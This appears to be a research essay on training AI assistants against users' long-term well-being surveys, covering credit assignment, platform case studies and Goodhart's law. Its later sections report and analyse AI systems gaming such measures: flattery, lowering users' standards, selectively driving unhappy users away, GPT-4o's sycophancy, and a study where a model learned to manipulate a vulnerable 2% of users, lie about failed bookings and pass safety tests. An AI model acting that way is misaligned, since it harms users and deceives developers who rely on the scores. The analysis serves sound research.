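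Kirk and colleagues also found that people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. The gap shrank because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Yet over the month they became sadder about the conversations ending, and more so with the warm versions. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern.

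Developers usually collect ratings within a single conversation. In this trial, first-day ratings would have overstated a warm chatbot's later appeal nearly threefold. They also would not have shown that using it for a month failed to improve people's emotional health.

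## How could survey answers become a training signal?

A company that no longer trusts ratings given during a conversation could instead reward its model based on how users say they are doing weeks or months later. But a well-being survey scores a user's life as a whole, and training requires a score for each reply or conversation.

*Surveys Without Questions* (Sinha, Jain and colleagues, 2020) lists three problems with firms' surveys of their online customers. Few people answer, each answer describes a single moment, and the firm can't tell which interactions an answer refers to. All three are worse for a well-being survey, which also covers things the product didn't affect. A user's answers in June may reflect a new job and a sick parent as well as 50 conversations with an assistant.

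### One questionnaire after 50 conversations

The *credit-assignment problem* is how to work out which of many earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. Suppose the woman with the failing marriage has 50 conversations with the assistant, then answers the 12 items once, and her average has gone up by 0.5 points. In the 12th conversation, the assistant persuaded her to see a counsellor, which helped a lot. In the other 49, it mostly agreed with her complaints, which did her no good.

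The simplest training rule would give all 50 of the user's conversations the same reward, so the model would learn to agree with people as well as to suggest counsellors. If her mother had died that month and her well-being score had fallen, the rule would have penalized the advice to see a counsellor.

With enough users, the effects of events like a death in the family average out, but this can take hundreds of thousands of people. Suppose 50 conversations together raise people's scores by 0.5 points, which is more than we would expect from the trials so far. Each conversation then adds 0.01 points on average. With the American standard deviation of 1.66 and a correlation of 0.7 between first and last scores, a trial could detect the effect of all 50 conversations with about 90 people in each group. Detecting the effect of one conversation, which is one-fiftieth as large, would take 2,500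 (50²) times as many people, or about 220,000 in each group. Even a trial that large would only show whether one conversation helped on average, and a model has to learn which of thousands of possible replies are better than others.

Survey scores can be biased even in a large sample. People who ask an assistant about divorce are probably going through a hard time, so those conversations will tend to get low scores however good the advice was. Unless the developer randomizes the replies or adjusts carefully for how users were doing at the start, the model may learn to steer conversations away from divorce.

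Anderson and colleagues warn that when the signal that matters is rare and noisy, training tends to optimize for whatever signal is plentiful. For a chatbot, the plentiful signal is usually whether the user liked the last reply. They describe three ways to build a better signal, which require very different amounts of resources.

### Scoring single replies

The method that needs the fewest resources is to score each reply for behaviours that psychologists link to well-being. Anderson and colleagues suggest checking whether a reply helps the user live with uncertainty instead of settling on an answer too early, whether it encourages her to consider another person's perspective, and whether it supports her without endorsing her interpretation. If the woman writes that her husband came home late again and must be having an affair, a good reply would acknowledge her worry, point out that lateness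 alone doesn't prove an affair, and ask what else might explain it.

A human or a judge model can score this immediately from the text. Nobody observes or predicts the woman's later well-being, so the behaviour itself is the proxy, and the only evidence linking it to well-being is earlier research. One review that Anderson and colleagues cite is about flexible perspective-taking and emotional well-being. Even if people who can see things from several perspectives are happier, it doesn't follow that a chatbot makes someone happier by prompting her to do so. Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers would have to validate these markers against outcomes that matter.

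### Predicting the outcome

A more expensive approach is to train a second model, called a *value model*, to predict a user's follow-up survey answers from part of a conversation. The developer would collect follow-up answers from some users and train the value model on those answers and the users' conversations. The developer could then use it to score the conversations of people who never answer a survey.

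A value model can also divide one late answer among many replies. Anderson and colleagues refer to *potential-based shaping*, a technique from 1999. In its simplest form, each reply earns the change in the prediction:

$$r_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the predicted outcome before reply *t*, $V_{t+1}$ is the prediction after it, and $r_t$ is the reward for the reply. Suppose the value model first predicts that the woman will score 5.0 in six months. The assistant suggests a counsellor and the prediction rises to 5.4, so that reply gets a reward of +0.4. The assistant then agrees that her husband is selfish and the prediction drops to 5.2, so that reply gets −0.2. Six months later she actually scores 5.1, which adds a final correction of −0.1.

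The three numbers add up to +0.1, which is her actual score minus the first prediction. The predictions in between affect which reply gets the credit, but they cancel out of the total. So a poor value model may slow learning, but it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most in the long run. Anderson and colleagues note that this helps only with assigning credit. Somebody still has to choose the outcome, and the method assigns credit just as efficiently for a badly chosen one.

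The cancelling also depends on the final correction. If the woman never fills in the survey, the total stays at +0.2, and the assistant is rewarded for raising a prediction. Most users would not fill in the survey either, so the prediction would be the proxy for them.

Predictions of people's survey answers can be quite weak. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large online platforms, five of which were already using survey questions about individual posts or videos. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation.

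People's well-being scores are fairly stable, so a value model might predict this month's score accurately from last month's. But that part of the prediction provides no signal for training an assistant. The developer would need to check how much the prediction improves when the value model is given the conversation as well as the user's starting score.

Developers can also skip surveys during training. Sinha and colleagues inferred customers' satisfaction from their clicks and used real survey answers only to test the result. They report reasonable agreement, and their inferred ratings predicted purchases better than the customers' own ratings did. That is useful to a shop, but if the aim were well-being, it would be a reason to suspect that the score measured willingness to buy.

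### Comparing whole conversations

The most expensive approach is to wait for outcomes, then train the model to prefer the conversations or series of conversations that turned out well. Anderson and colleagues give the example of preferring conversations that end in less regret to ones after which the user thinks "I wish I'd seen it sooner." This resembles ordinary preference training, except that the preference is based on a later outcome instead of someone's first impression.

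The developer observes a real outcome for every conversation it compares, so it doesn't have to predict one. But the survey question it uses to measure that outcome is a proxy for benefit. For example, a woman who stays in a bad marriage may report no regret because she never finds out how leaving would have gone.

A developer could use survey answers to compare whole conversations, without having to decide which reply deserved the credit. But if one user regrets leaving her husband and another is glad he changed jobs, the developer can learn very little about the advice they got. For a fair comparison, the developer could randomly assign people with similar problems to different versions of the assistant and compare their outcomes. Each round would take months, and by then a newer model might have replaced the one that gave the advice.

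Anderson and colleagues would use any of these signals only alongside separate targets for helpfulness, truthfulness and the user's agency, and would set explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation.

### An opt-in mode

Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one widely available mode optimized for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. If the woman chose the coach, it would sometimes disagree with her, briefly explain why in terms of her own goals, and let her overrule it. The default mode could stay as it is, since immediate approval is a reasonable target for summaries and computer code.

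Established questionnaires have a limited role in this plan. Anderson and colleagues propose the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which measures Seligman's five components of well-being, for "study-level evaluation", meaning comparisons between groups of users. The training methods they describe use narrower outcomes, such as regret and clarity. They don't rule out training on questionnaires, and write elsewhere that validated ones make long-term outcomes "useful optimization targets". But questionnaires are more practical for group comparisons, because comparing two versions of an assistant takes far fewer people than learning from single conversations.

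A developer could instead leave the training alone and add features such as a coach button or reminders to take a break. Anderson and colleagues argue that a model trained to win approval would keep working against such features. They may be right, but a developer could test this prediction fairly easily by giving the existing model coaching instructions and comparing it with a retrained one.

Results from an opt-in mode would also be hard to generalise. People who choose a coach presumably want to be challenged, so their improvement would not show that the same treatment suits everyone else.

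### Adding flourishing to the objective

The equation from Ruan and colleagues, $R = \alpha\Pi + \beta F$, adds flourishing (*F*) to what companies already aim for, such as profit or engagement (Π). The weights α and β set how much each counts in the total, *R*. In one version, *F* is a weighted sum of six dimensions, with the weights adding up to 1. In another, it is a sum over everyone affected, which can give extra weight to the worst off.

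Suppose a company measures both engagement and flourishing on a scale from 0 to 10. Version A of its assistant scores 8 for engagement and 6.0 for flourishing, and version B scores 5 and 6.3. If the weights on engagement (α) and flourishing (β) are both 0.5, A's total is 7.0 and B's is 5.65. B's total is higher only if β is more than ten times as large as α. Differences in well-being between versions are likely to be small, so a company could include flourishing in its formula and still release the version it would have chosen for engagement alone.

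Raising β toward 1, as Ruan and colleagues eventually want, would not by itself make flourishing the dominant aim, because the equation doesn't require α to shrink. If both weights were 1, version A would still score higher, 14 to 11.3.

The formula also doesn't solve the credit-assignment problem. Ruan and colleagues have a second equation in which changes in flourishing depend on AI, institutions and the environment together, but neither equation shows how to turn such a change into a reward for one reply. They don't claim to have done this. They call their equations "normative and analytical representations" and warn that the framework is not ready to serve as a reward function, so the formula is best understood as a statement of priorities.

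### YouTube's stars and Kuaishou's button

Video platforms have used survey answers in their recommendation systems for about a decade. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) uses public posts, interviews, financial reports and papers by company employees to describe what YouTube and Facebook did.

YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, and then by how long people watched. According to Stray, it began adding measures of satisfaction around 2015, though a spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019) put the change in 2016. YouTube says it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time spent on the video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five. It then applies the value-model approach to individual videos, using a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Engineers test the predictions against real answers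 kept out of the model's training.

Outsiders know less about how much weight YouTube gives the answers. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019), a technical paper by YouTube engineers, distinguishes engagement objectives, such as clicks, from satisfaction objectives, such as likes and ratings, but the passage Stray quotes gives no weights. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a system that combines predictions of short-term behaviour into a single ranking score meant to serve long-term satisfaction. YouTube's system still took surveys into account in 2025, according to Search Engine Journal.

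YouTube considers accuracy as well as viewers' satisfaction. It notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it uses human evaluators' judgements of accuracy to demote such videos. An assistant trained on users' satisfaction would need a similar check, because users can be satisfied with false advice.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, trains its recommendation system on answers to a single question, "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of viewers who see it respond, which works out to less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

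If the system learned from the survey answers together with clicks and watch time, the answers would have almost no influence because there are so few of them. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate, small part of the model on the answers and use it to adjust the main ranking. They report that satisfaction rose in experiments on the live platform. They also argue that the question is valid because satisfied viewers engaged more than usual with the video and dissatisfied viewers less. But the company introduced the question because engagement is an unreliable guide to satisfaction, so this agreement is weak evidence that the question is valid.

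Both companies avoid the hardest part of the credit-assignment problem because each survey answer is about one video. Cunningham and colleagues call these *item-level surveys* and distinguish them from *user-level surveys*, which ask about a person's overall experience or attitudes. The WHOQOL and the 12-item measure are both user-level. Kuaishou and YouTube have shown that a company can train on survey answers, but not that it can train on answers about a person's whole life. Cunningham and colleagues also report that changes in ranking seldom affect users' well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

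Even for simpler outcomes, short tests can mislead. When YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen after three months. Platforms usually test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so a typical test would have ended before watch time recovered.

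Asking people what they would ideally like to see may be a quicker way to get a useful signal. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on people's ideal preferences with recommendations based on their actual ones. People were less drawn to the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but they felt better off and were more willing to pay for the service. An assistant could ask the woman at the start what she hopes to get from their conversations, though even if she felt better off afterward, that would not show that she was.

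### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In December 2017, two Facebook researchers published a post saying that people can benefit from interacting with those they care about, while passively scrolling through posts may make them feel worse. A month later, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new goal for the company's product teams, "meaningful social interactions". The head of News Feed said that News Feed would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up.

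Zuckerberg told investors that the company would measure this with a survey. For years it had asked a panel of thousands of people to name the most meaningful content they had seen, on Facebook or elsewhere. In the longer extract in Stray's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (2020), Zuckerberg calls their answers the "ground truth" that the company designs its systems to reach.

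From these statements, Stray infers that Facebook trained a model on the panel's answers to predict meaningful interactions, then used the predictions in its ranking. This inference is reasonable, but Facebook had not published a full description of the system. The panel question Zuckerberg described was about content, not life satisfaction. The link to well-being came from research on active and passive use, so the system was optimizing for predicted survey answers about something researchers thought was good for people.

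When Stray wrote, Facebook had published no evaluation of whether users' well-being improved. It had told investors that related changes to video recommendations reduced time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. This is good evidence that the company changed what people saw and accepted at least a short-term drop in use, but it doesn't show that users were better off.

*A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* notes that the Facebook Files, published three years after Zuckerberg's announcement, showed many ways in which social media still harmed users' well-being. Cunningham and colleagues describe an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 that used two survey questions, whether a post was good for the world and whether it was bad for the world. The posts that reached the most people did worse than average on both. In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting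 political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares. These findings don't prove that the 2018 change harmed people, because none of them comes from comparing users with and without it.

### What is known about AI developers

Much less is public about how AI developers use measures of long-term well-being. Anderson and colleagues write that companies rarely find out whether a conversation later changed a user's behaviour or helped with the problem. They add that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering, as one would expect from training on approval. But they are academics outside the industry, and a company could be training on follow-up surveys without announcing it.

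Some developers measure effects on users over several days or weeks. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on the four-week trial that measured loneliness, and Google DeepMind ran the trial of personalised chatbots. Both trials used people's answers to compare versions of a chatbot, which doesn't require training on those answers. Anderson and colleagues want companies to state whether each mode is optimized for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, which would let users and auditors check the mode's behaviour against that aim.

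## What goes wrong when a system is optimized against well-being scores?

A company that trains its assistant on survey answers, or releases whichever version scores best, selects for high scores. Goodhart's law predicts that those scores will then become a poorer guide to how users are doing. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Surveying more users corrects only the regressional form.

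### Regressional: picking the luckiest variant

Suppose a company tests many variants of its assistant and keeps the one whose users report the largest gain. Each reported gain is the true gain plus some error, so the winner is probably good, but it has probably been lucky too. Its expected true gain is

$$E[G \mid M] = r \times M$$

Here *M* is the reported gain and *G* is the true gain, both relative to the average variant. The reliability *r* is the share of the variation in reported gains that comes from real differences between variants. If *r* is 0.5 and the winner's reported gain is 3 standard deviations, its expected true gain is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 of those standard deviations. The calculation assumes that true gains and errors are both normally distributed.

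Here *r* describes the comparison between variants, which can be noisy even if the questionnaire is good. The reliability can therefore be 0.5 even though the 12-item measure had an alpha of 0.875 among Americans. Suppose the variants' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and users' scores have a standard deviation of 2. With 1,600 users per variant, the typical error in an average is 2/√1,600, or 0.05 points, as large as the differences the company is looking for. The reliability is then 0.5. A winner 3 standard deviations above average would show a gain of 0.21 points, but only about 0.11 of that would be real. With nine times as many users, the reliability would rise to 0.9.

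The company should still pick the top scorer in this case. Arbital's AI alignment article *Goodhart's Curse* notes that when the measure and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the highest score is the best way to get a high value of the goal.

This is no longer true if some estimates are much noisier than others. In Arbital's example, five options are each worth $10, and estimates of them are typically off by $2. Five others each lose $20, but estimates of those are typically off by $100. Someone who chooses the highest estimate will pick a losing option about nine times in ten. A company could make the same mistake by comparing a variant that had 100 testers with one that had 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The company would move each estimate towards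 the average, and move the noisier ones further.

The calculation also depends on the normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result of heavy optimization depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are more common.

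Ordinary survey noise is probably harmless in this respect, because answers can't go above 10 and a company averages over many people. But suppose 500 variants show gains of less than 0.2 points in users' average reported well-being, and one more variant has learned to flatter its users. That variant shows a gain of 0.7 points while its users' lives get slightly worse. The company would choose it because of the error in its score, and surveying more users would only make the company more confident in the choice.

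*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to including the regressional form on the list because it doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The economist Charles Goodhart was describing statistical regularities that collapse when someone uses them for control, and no such regularity collapses when a lucky variant wins. The objection is fair, but a company that ignores the effect will still overstate its results.

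### Extremal: scores nobody has seen before

In the extremal form, optimization pushes people or systems into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure.

When an ordinary user's contentment with their relationships rises from 4 to 7, there has usually been some real improvement. A model trained hard to raise that score might lead many users to answer 10 to everything. Presumably few people in the validation studies answered this way, so those studies can't show what such answers mean. Some of these users may have wonderful lives, while others may have stopped thinking critically about anything the assistant says.

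A value model, which predicts later survey answers from conversations, has the same weakness. The developer trains it on current conversations. As the assistant learns to write in ways that raise the predictions, its conversations will look less and less like the training data, and the predictions may be badly wrong.

### Causal: changing the sign and not the thing

Two things can be correlated without one causing the other, so raising one may not raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but a model rewarded for length can write longer answers that are no better.

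People with close friends may mention them often in conversation and may also score well on the relationship items. A value model could then learn to predict higher scores whenever a user mentions friends. An assistant trained on those predictions would learn to ask about friends all the time, which may be pleasant but doesn't give a lonely user more friends.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the most direct version of this problem *metric manipulation*. Their example is a teacher who raises pupils' grades by changing them, which teaches the pupils nothing. An assistant does much the same if it persuades a user to give a higher well-being score without improving the user's well-being.

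### Adversarial: people with their own aims

In the adversarial form, somebody has different goals from the person who chose the measure. The usual example, which may not be true, is that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Suppose a company ties its product team's bonuses to users' flourishing scores. The team could raise the scores without helping users by moving the survey from Monday morning to Friday evening, or by sending reminders only to people who recently gave a thumbs-up. Users could distort the scores too. If a low score led to a long series of follow-up questions about their well-being from the assistant, many people would answer 8 to everything to avoid them.

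The model could also manipulate the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover this possibility because the models it studied in 2022 weren't capable enough, and it says its results might not hold for later models.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* describes "adversarial" as too broad a category to be very useful. The survey examples support this, since a company would respond quite differently to a dishonest manager, a bored user and a manipulative model.

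### Goods the score leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate survey can cause harm when used as a target if it omits something important. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a mathematical model. In the model, a person cares about several goods and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one good means less of another. An AI system maximizes a score that counts only some of the goods.

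Suppose a user has 100 units of time and effort to divide among happiness, health, relationships and skill. Each good is worth the square root of the units spent on it, so the first few units matter most:

$$U = \sqrt{h} + \sqrt{p} + \sqrt{r} + \sqrt{k}, \qquad h + p + r + k = 100$$

Here *h* is the number of units that go to happiness, *p* to physical and mental health, *r* to relationships and *k* to skill. The survey measures the first three goods correctly but leaves out skill.

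| | Units for each of the three counted goods | Units for skill | Survey score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| Part of the way | 32 | 4 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Highest survey score | 33.3 | 0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

Equal shares are best for the user, but the system moves every unit away from skill because each move raises the score. By the end, the survey score has risen 15%, while the user is 13% worse off.

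Most of the harm comes from removing the user's last few units of skill. The user loses about 1.0 in total as skill falls from 25 units to 4, and another 1.7 as it falls from 4 to zero. A system that stopped early would do much less harm and still get almost as high a survey score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general version of this result. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted good ends up at its lowest possible level. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the person's true welfare eventually falls below any given level. One condition is that an omitted good can get bad enough to cause this. The example doesn't meet that condition, because skill can't fall below 0 and the total can't fall below 17.3.

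The model's example is a website that recommends content. The four goods are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and community well-being, which is very hard to measure. The designers' score counts only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes this score, total value rises at first but then falls below where it started. The same eventually happens for every other pair of goods the designers could have chosen.

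The model makes several assumptions that may not hold for a chatbot:

- The goods compete for fixed resources. In real life they can also help each other. If skill at work made the user happier, a system that maximized happiness would have a reason to preserve some of it.
- The system controls how the user divides up all 100 units. An assistant influences only a small part of most people's lives.
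- The optimization continues until the score can't go any higher. The model says nothing about how long that takes.

### Neth's objections

The philosopher Sven Neth accepts the general worry but thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell chose the wrong condition for it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* focuses on an assumption called *compactness*, which roughly means that if you keep changing the world in any direction, you eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than whatever level you set.

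Neth argues that this condition is too weak, because it can hold even when optimizing the score makes things better. In one of his examples, the only goods are happiness and beauty, and the score counts only happiness. Optimizing it raises happiness to about 4.25 and lowers beauty to 0, its minimum. Someone who starts with 2 of each goes from a total of 4 to about 4.25, while someone who starts with 3 of each drops from 6 to about 4.25.

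The condition is also too strong, because it rules out any case with a limit to how bad things can get. That includes the square-root example, where optimizing the survey score still makes the user worse off.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds when the best possible state includes more than the bare minimum of at least one good that the score omits. Optimizing the score can then never lead to the best state. *Actual Balance* holds when people now have more than the minimum of some omitted good, and every state in which they had only the minimum would be worse than today. Optimizing the score then eventually leaves them worse off than doing nothing.

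Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the good and the person. It's plausible for autonomy, because few people would entirely give up making their own decisions for any amount of happiness or health. It's much less clear for the housing officer's letter-writing. It fails for a user who starts with 88 units in skill and 4 in each of the other goods. She may have been working far too hard, and her total rises from 15.4 to 17.3 when the system optimizes the survey score.

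Neth also points out that a measure can differ from the goal in ways other than omitting goods. It can give the right goods the wrong weights, or track something merely correlated with what matters. The average score on the 12-item measure probably has all three problems. It omits skill, weights six domains equally for want of a better rule, and records how content people are with their relationships instead of how good those relationships are.

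Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the goods that the score omits constant, or regularly changing which goods it counts. Neth objects that these solutions require someone to measure the omitted goods, and that people use a simplified score because they can't measure them. This is a serious problem for something like autonomy, but a smaller one for writing skill, which a developer could test but may not have.

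### Raising the answer without improving the life

Scores on a well-being questionnaire depend on what people say about themselves, so an assistant could raise them in at least five ways without improving anyone's life.

The assistant could lift the user's mood before a survey by being especially funny and encouraging that day. The user would feel better while answering, but the effect might be gone by the next morning.

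An assistant could raise a user's well-being score by lowering her standards. The woman with the failing marriage might report more contentment if the assistant convinced her that most marriages are unhappy. This would be a response shift caused by the assistant.

A system optimized against well-being scores may raise them by flattering users. Someone who hears every day that they are thoughtful and brave may come to rate their own character more highly. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced that they were in the right.

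An assistant could raise the average score by changing who answers the survey. Suppose half of a company's users would answer 8 and half would answer 4, so the true average is 6. If 60% of the happy users respond but only 20% of the unhappy ones do, the survey average is 7. An assistant could cause this by being slightly cold to unhappy users, so that more of them leave before the survey.

A system optimized against well-being scores could steer users towards wants that are easy to satisfy. If a man wants to repair his relationship with his daughter, an assistant could gradually interest him in collecting stamps instead. His satisfaction might well go up, because stamps are much easier to get than a reconciliation.

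None of these methods requires the model to plan anything or even to say anything false. Training makes whatever behavior preceded high scores more likely, and the survey answers alone don't show what produced the scores.

The same behaviour is sometimes good for people. A friend who tells a perfectionist to lower her standards may be giving good advice, and some ambitions are worth dropping. A hedonist would count any lasting improvement in mood as a benefit, however it came about. One reasonable test is whether the user would still welcome the change after learning how and why the assistant caused it, and the man with the stamps probably would not.

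### Which of the 12 items could talk alone raise?

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how someone could game a measure before they adopt it. The table applies this exercise to the 12-item measure, starting with the answers that look easiest to raise by talk alone. The order is based on judgement rather than experiment.

| Item | What an assistant could tell the user | What might contradict it |
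|---|---|---|
| Always doing good | You are kinder than most people | Very little |
| Putting off happiness for later | Getting through your week took real discipline | Very little |
| Understanding one's purpose | Your life fits into a larger story | Very little |
| Whether activities are worthwhile | Your work matters more than you think | Boredom, or losing the job |
| Satisfaction with life | Most people have it worse | A serious setback |
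| Contentment with friendships | Everyone's friends drift away | A lonely weekend |
| Relationships as satisfying as one wants | Nobody gets everything they want from other people | A friend with a happier marriage |
| Usual happiness | Something cheerful, just before the survey | The next bad day |
| Mental health | Everyone feels like this sometimes | Symptoms that get worse |
| Physical health | Aches are normal at your age | Pain, or a diagnosis |
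| Worry about monthly bills | It will work out | Next month's bills |
| Worry about safety, food or housing | You are very unlikely to be evicted | An eviction notice |

Scores for character and purpose look easiest to raise through reassurance, because ordinary life rarely corrects people's mistakes about either. A man who wrongly thinks he always does good may never find out, but he will learn within a month if he wrongly thinks he can afford his rent. Reassurance can still reduce money worries for a while, and it would work best on people who don't check their bank statements.

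Higher scores on a few items can hide losses on others. Suppose the assistant raised the woman's answers on both character items and both meaning items by 2 points each. Her average would rise from 5.0 to 5.7, where it was before the separation, even though she would still be worried about the rent and unhappy with her relationships.

Answers to the survey items may be harder to change than the table suggests. In the chatbot trials, well-being scores barely changed, even when people talked with a warm chatbot for a month, but nobody had trained those chatbots to raise the scores. Talking can also bring real improvements, as it does in psychotherapy. If a user reports a stronger sense of purpose, the developer can't tell from her answer whether the assistant helped her find a purpose or just told her she had one.

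### What happened with GPT-4o

The best-known real case involves a much simpler signal than a well-being survey. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

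OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

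User approval affected the decision to release the model as well as its training. A small number of users tested the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because of the positive user results. It later described this as "the wrong call". Managers could make the same mistake with a well-being survey that was never used in training, if they relied on a good average score and ignored people who had noticed something wrong.

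### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Some months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced more extreme behaviour in a controlled setting. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly collected ratings and retrained the model on them, as a company might do with those from real customers.

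The experiments covered four situations. When users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated encouragement highly, the model learned to encourage them. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. It learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. When a flight booking failed because of a technical error, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model had already had safety training.

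In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their personality and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. This is particularly worrying for a survey average, because manipulating 2% of users into raising their answers by 5 points each would raise the average by 0.1 points, as much as slightly improving everyone's life.

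Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking example the model stopped lying and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

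They also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, and it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers, but it suggests that an assistant can use the language of well-being while doing the opposite of what its developer meant.

The main weakness of the study is that its users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed them to reward bad behaviour. They acknowledge that most real people would not respond this way, but argue that a small minority would be enough. Later trials by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues partly support the study, because real people rated sycophantic chatbots more highly, so training on ratings would favour sycophancy. But the researchers had made those chatbots sycophantic themselves, so the trials don't show that such training would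 make a chatbot sycophantic. The study also used a small model from 2024. Stronger models and better training methods may give different results, and Williams and colleagues expect them to lead to more effective manipulation.

All of this evidence concerns approval of a chatbot or its answers. There may not yet be direct evidence of what happens when a developer trains a model on a validated well-being questionnaire. The experiments make it plausible that such a model would manipulate survey answers, but they can't show how common or serious the manipulation would be.

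### Is a broad, delayed survey harder to game?

Defenders of well-being surveys can reply that a thumbs-up is about the easiest signal to game, since a user gives it in a second, right after reading something pleasant. A survey months later covers many parts of life, and by then the user has seen the consequences. Someone with a fake flight booking might give a thumbs-up that evening, but not after finding out at the airport that the booking is fake. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failed update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

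This addresses some of the problems well. A cheerful mood on the day of one conversation won't last six months, and reassurance about money will probably have worn off too. Breadth also helps, because if an assistant cheers a user up while he falls behind on his rent, a lower score on one item may offset the higher score on another. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, agrees that combining several imperfect measures can reduce some of the problems. But breadth helps much less if the company uses only the average, since higher scores on character can then offset lower ones on money.

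Surveying users later makes other problems worse. An assistant that talks with a user for six months has time to change the user's standards or wants. Fewer people respond to a late survey, so the results depend more on who does. Some researchers expect manipulation to be worst when a system optimizes over long periods. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to their training method being too unstable over longer conversations, not to an absence of danger.

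Training on predicted survey answers also removes part of the protection that the survey's delay gives. The value model scores a conversation immediately, so the assistant can learn to get high scores from the value model long before any user answers the survey. Training on real answers alone would make it hard to learn either manipulative tricks or good advice, because the signal is so noisy.

Defenders can also say that a company that doesn't optimize for well-being will probably go on optimizing for engagement or approval, which leave out far more. The square-root example supports them. If engagement counts only happiness, the system will put all 100 units into happiness, and the user's total will be √100, or 10. Switching to the survey that counts three goods would raise the total to 17.3, though the best possible is 20.

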